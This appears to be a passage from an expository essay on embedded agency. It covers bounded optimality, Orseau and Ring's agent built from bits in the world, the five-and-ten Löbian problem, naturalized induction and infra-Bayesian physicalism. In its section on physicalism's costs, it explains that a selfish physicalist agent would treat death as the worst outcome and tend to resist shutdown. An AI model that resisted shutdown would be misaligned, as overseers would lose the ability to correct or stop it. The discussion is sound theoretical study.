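Here $\Pi^M$ is the set of programs that machine M can run, p(q) is the probability of environment q, h is the history that the program and the environment produce together, and u is the utility of that history. In each cycle the machine runs the program for a fixed time, such as a hundredth of a second. If the program hasn't chosen an action by then, the machine takes a default action and the program continues its calculation in the next cycle.

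Russell and Subramanian illustrate their results with an automated mail sorter. Suppose a letter arrives every second, and any letter the machine hasn't dealt with falls into a reject bin. A quick program needs half a second per letter and sorts 90% correctly. A careful program sorts 99% of the letters it processes correctly but needs three seconds for each, so it misses two out of three and sorts only 33% of all letters correctly. The quick program is therefore better on this machine, but on a machine four times as fast, the careful program keeps up with the letters and is better.

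A machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so there must be a best one, or several tied for best. A real machine can therefore always meet this ideal. Orseau and Ring write that AIXI on the same machine "would compute forever, never taking any action at all".

The best program can be hard to find. Russell and Subramanian construct bounded-optimal agents for a simple class of machines, but a general search through all programs of 1,000 bits would have to compare about $2^{1000}$ of them. The designer also has to specify the environments and their probabilities. Orseau and Ring suggest using a universal prior, as AIXI does, and letting the program rewrite itself. No computer can then compare the programs exactly, but the comparison is needed only once, before the agent is built, and the program it selects is computable.

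In bounded optimality, the agent is still separate from its environment, which receives only its actions. Two programs that take the same actions at the same times get the same score, even if one makes the computer much hotter. The framework therefore can't account for an Omega that measures the computer's temperature. As with AIXI, nothing in the environment can damage or destroy the program.

### An agent made of bits in the world

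Orseau and Ring remove the remaining separation in two steps. The first moves the agent's code and memory into the environment. In each cycle, the current program proposes a successor, and the environment returns the actual successor, which may be the proposed program, an edited version, or rubbish. The agent can in principle predict that its engineers will update its code. But an outside machine with unlimited computing power still runs whatever code the environment returns.

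They then remove the outside machine, so that the world's own laws compute the agent. The best agent is now the best set of bits to put into the world at the start:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde l}}V(\pi_1),\qquad V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t\in\Pi}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

The agent starts as a string $\pi_1$ of at most $\tilde l$ bits, and $\pi_t$ is what the world has turned that string into by step t. The probability ρ describes how the world behaves, u is the utility of what has happened so far, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight given to step t.

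This formula maximizes only over the initial bits. Everything the agent does afterwards is part of what the world does to those bits. Orseau and Ring conclude that only the programmers who write the initial program make a genuine choice, and add that they are part of the world too.

Their example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells in which a simple rule determines whether each cell is alive or dead at the next step, based on its current state and its neighbours. The agent is a square of cells, and its utility is 1 for every step in which a particular pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart. Suppose an undefended heart has a 10% chance of being destroyed at each step, so it survives 9 steps on average. If a different arrangement of the agent's cells deflects most gliders and cuts the risk to 1%, the heart survives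 99 steps on average, so that arrangement scores higher under the formula.

In a world this simple, a large enough computer could find the best agent. Suppose the agent is a 10 by 10 square of cells and only the next 10 steps matter. Influences travel at most one cell per step, so the computer needs to consider only a 30 by 30 square. It could go through all $2^{900}$ ways to fill that square, about $10^{271}$, and count how many steps the heart survives in each.

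Under this approach, a robot that will drop an anvil on its own head gets a low value as long as ρ correctly describes what anvils do to chips. The robot doesn't need a concept of death, because the formula selects programs that avoid anvils for whatever reason. Orseau and Ring say the same about self-reference, which the best agent may handle or ignore, depending on which works better in its environment.

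But the designer now has to know ρ, which stands for the universe we live in, and Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight into ρ". They suggest using a universal mixture adjusted with everything we know. Wyeth and Hutter grant that the model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it makes so few assumptions.

The complaint is fair if we want a design for an agent. Shannon's procedure for chess specifies how a machine should compare moves, whereas this formula compares finished programs without specifying how any of them should think. With ρ fixed, it ranks robots by how well they do, which we could also do by watching them. It is less empty than Yudkowsky's residual term R, though, because someone could write a program to evaluate it in the Game of Life.

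### Choosing from the inside

A theory of how an embedded agent should think has to define what it means for the agent to choose. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the agent's action is a fact about the world it belongs to, and that it ends up taking only one action. In one of their examples, an agent choosing between a five-dollar bill and a ten is certain it will take the five, so it can't evaluate taking the ten. In another, an agent that reasons by proof reaches a definite but wrong answer.

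The agent looks for proofs of what it would get from taking the five and from taking the ten. If it proves that the five pays more, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. It knows its own code and the rules of the game, under which it gets whatever it takes. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0".

1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the five.
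2. The agent gets 5, so the first half of P is true. It doesn't take the ten, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, so the second half is true as well.
3. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the agent can prove that.
4. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, anyone who can prove that a proof of P would make P true can also prove P.
5. So P does have a proof, and the agent takes the five.

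An agent with too little time to find the proof gives up and takes the ten. With enough time it always takes the five, so extra computing power makes this agent worse.

### Simple worlds and bridges

Bensinger wants to replace Solomonoff induction with what he calls naturalized induction. AIXI looks for the shortest program that would produce its percepts. A naturalized agent would look for the simplest lawful universe in which something with its data is likely to arise. Each of its hypotheses combines a world that follows its own laws with a bridge that specifies where in that world the agent's experiences occur. AIXI's link between experience and world is fixed, but a naturalized agent could revise it based on evidence. The agent could therefore consider a hypothesis in which someone wipes the chip that holds its memories and the bridge makes its later experiences depend on the blank chip.

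*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel (2021), argues that the laws of physics may be short, but a bridge takes many more bits to describe, because it has to specify which part of the universe is the robot's camera and how the camera's voltages correspond to pixels. A bridge to a clump of dust in outer space is about as long, so an agent with a simplicity prior would start out thinking it is about as likely to be the dust as the robot.

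Solomonoff's predictor can tolerate the bridge's added length, because a 1,000-bit bridge leads to at most about 1,000 extra mistakes. Kosoy and Appel reply that practical learners may fare much worse. For example, an agent rewarded only for entering a password of n binary digits needs about $2^n$ attempts to learn it, so 20 digits can take a million attempts.

They have a second objection to describing the world from the agent's point of view. The hypothesis "the world works as before until every pixel goes black, and then everything changes" needs only a few more bits than "the world works as before", so AIXI would be quite unsure what happens after someone throws a towel over its camera. This uncertainty makes no sense from outside, since a towel on a camera doesn't affect the laws of physics.

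### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Kosoy and Appel's theory doesn't use bridge rules. It builds on infra-Bayesianism, which analyses learning agents when we can't assume that the true environment is in their hypothesis class, as Kosoy explains in the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). An agent smaller than its world can't hold a complete description of it, so its hypotheses must be able to leave things out. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent prepares for the worst one in the set. For example, a warehouse robot might be certain that a dropped box will fall, but assign no probability to which way another robot will turn. It plans for whichever turn would be worse. Its hypothesis can be true even though it omits most of the warehouse.

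In the "physicalism" part, a hypothesis describes how the physical world relates to the outputs of programs, and the agent uses it to work out which programs the universe is running. Roughly, the universe runs a program if the physical world would be different had the program produced a different output.

Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1. If the output is 1, a lamp is on with probability 0.9, and if it is 0, the lamp is on with probability 0.2. Whatever the output, the lamp is on with probability at least 0.2 and off with probability at least 0.1. These add up to 0.3, which is the part of the lamp's behaviour that doesn't depend on the program. Kosoy and Appel's bridge transform therefore gives a probability of at least 0.7 that the universe runs the program. The method can't rule out that the universe is running a program, because a closer look might still reveal an effect.

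The agent finds itself by working out where the universe runs the agent's source code, and on what inputs. It doesn't need a rule about cameras and voltages. A universe can contain zero, one or many copies of the agent, and a copy dies when the universe stops running that copy on new inputs.

The method needs the agent to be uncertain in the infra-Bayesian way. Kosoy explains that if we ask whether the universe is running "2 + 2", the answer is always yes, because the output is certain and we can't compare the world with one where it is different. For the same reason, the agent can't compare its future actions if it starts out certain that it will take the five.

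Physicalism also deals with the towel. A hypothesis in which the laws of physics change when the agent sees only black would have to describe the agent's source code within those laws. If the code is 10,000 bits long, that hypothesis would have about $2^{-10000}$ times the weight of ordinary physics, whereas an exception that took only 20 bits would have about a millionth of the weight. The same reasoning should help with the anvil, because ordinary physics predicts that a crushed chip stops running the agent's code, and a hypothesis in which the code keeps running needs a contrived exception.

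Kosoy and Appel also apply the idea to goals. To get the agent to make diamonds, a designer writes a simulation of some theory of physics in which "diamond" has a definite meaning. The agent then cares whether the universe runs the computations that correspond to a history with many diamonds. This avoids searching an unfamiliar program for something that looks like a diamond, but it requires the controversial view that value belongs to computations rather than to physical things.

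### What physicalism costs

The 2021 theory has a strange consequence, called the monotonicity principle, that the more computations the universe runs, the better the outcome must be for the agent. Suppose an agent can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green one. It must rank having neither as the worst outcome and having both as the best. Even if the red room is a torture chamber, the agent can't prefer never existing to living there. Any such agent must rank the destruction of the universe as the worst possible outcome. A selfish agent can never regret gaining another copy of itself and will tend to resist being shut down.

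A selfish physicalist agent, unlike AIXI, treats death as the worst outcome no matter where its designer sets zero on the reward scale. Humans can easily imagine fates worse than death, and Kosoy called this conflict the strongest objection to the theory. She and Appel suggest that humans may not be perfect physicalists, or that everyone should accept that death is the worst outcome. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) calls the requirement behind this result the biggest limitation of the earlier version and presents new definitions that remove it.

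Other gaps are more technical. The 2021 version covers only finite sets of possibilities and a fixed time horizon, and lacks a standard simplicity prior. Kosoy and Appel prove that their bridge transform has sensible properties, but not that a physicalist agent learns faster than a Cartesian one, though faster learning was part of the motivation. Even sympathetic readers have found the mathematics too hard to assess.

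The theory also has no equivalent of AIXI. Kosoy and Appel measure an agent's intelligence by how rarely a policy drawn at random does at least as well. If one random policy in 1,024 does, the agent scores 10 bits. They expect that scores have no upper limit, but that no agent can have an infinite score. An uncomputable agent has no score, because it has no source code for the universe to run. If they are right, a better agent is always possible, so nobody can define the best one.

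### Does AIXI win by default?

In *The Problem with AIXI*, Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI, objects that "'Let's be more naturalistic' is a bumper sticker, not an algorithm". Bensinger concedes that his alternative is informal and may have worse flaws that nobody has spotted, but replies that this doesn't make AIXI any less flawed. Xia answers that if nothing better is possible, AIXI's flaw isn't much of one.

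Cryptography offers some support for Bensinger. The early requirement for public-key encryption allowed leaks, which was a good reason to reject the requirement even if no one had yet thought of semantic security.

Xia's answer is harder to dismiss, because there may be no perfect embedded agent to find. Bensinger's evidence that we can do better, that humans don't drop anvils on their own heads, is weak because humans also have pain and parents to protect them. Orseau and Ring point out that an environment containing the agent's code can base rewards on that code. For every agent, there is therefore an environment that gives it nothing forever and gives every other agent full reward. So no embedded agent can do as well as all others in every environment, even in the long run. Any embedded ideal must be the best for a particular machine, a particular world or a limited range of environments.

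This justifies AIXI's failure to be the best agent everywhere, but not mistakes that other theories avoid. Under bounded optimality, a robot can settle for a rough plan when a forklift is approaching, and reflective AIXI has correct hypotheses about equally powerful agents. Theories can improve on AIXI on these points separately, but none yet does so on all of them.

AIXI's lack of a complete rival is a better reason to study it than to imitate it. Demski and Garrabrant say that AIXI makes them feel they understand how an agent outside its world works, and they want the same understanding of an agent inside it. A successor might even evaluate policies as AIXI does in worlds where agent and environment are separate. Kosoy and Appel prove that in such a world, if nothing simulates the agent, a selfish physicalist agent expects the same loss from each policy as a Cartesian agent would. But the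 two agents start from very different priors, since an intelligent physicalist gives little initial weight to worlds that meet these conditions, while an intelligent Cartesian gives little to any others.
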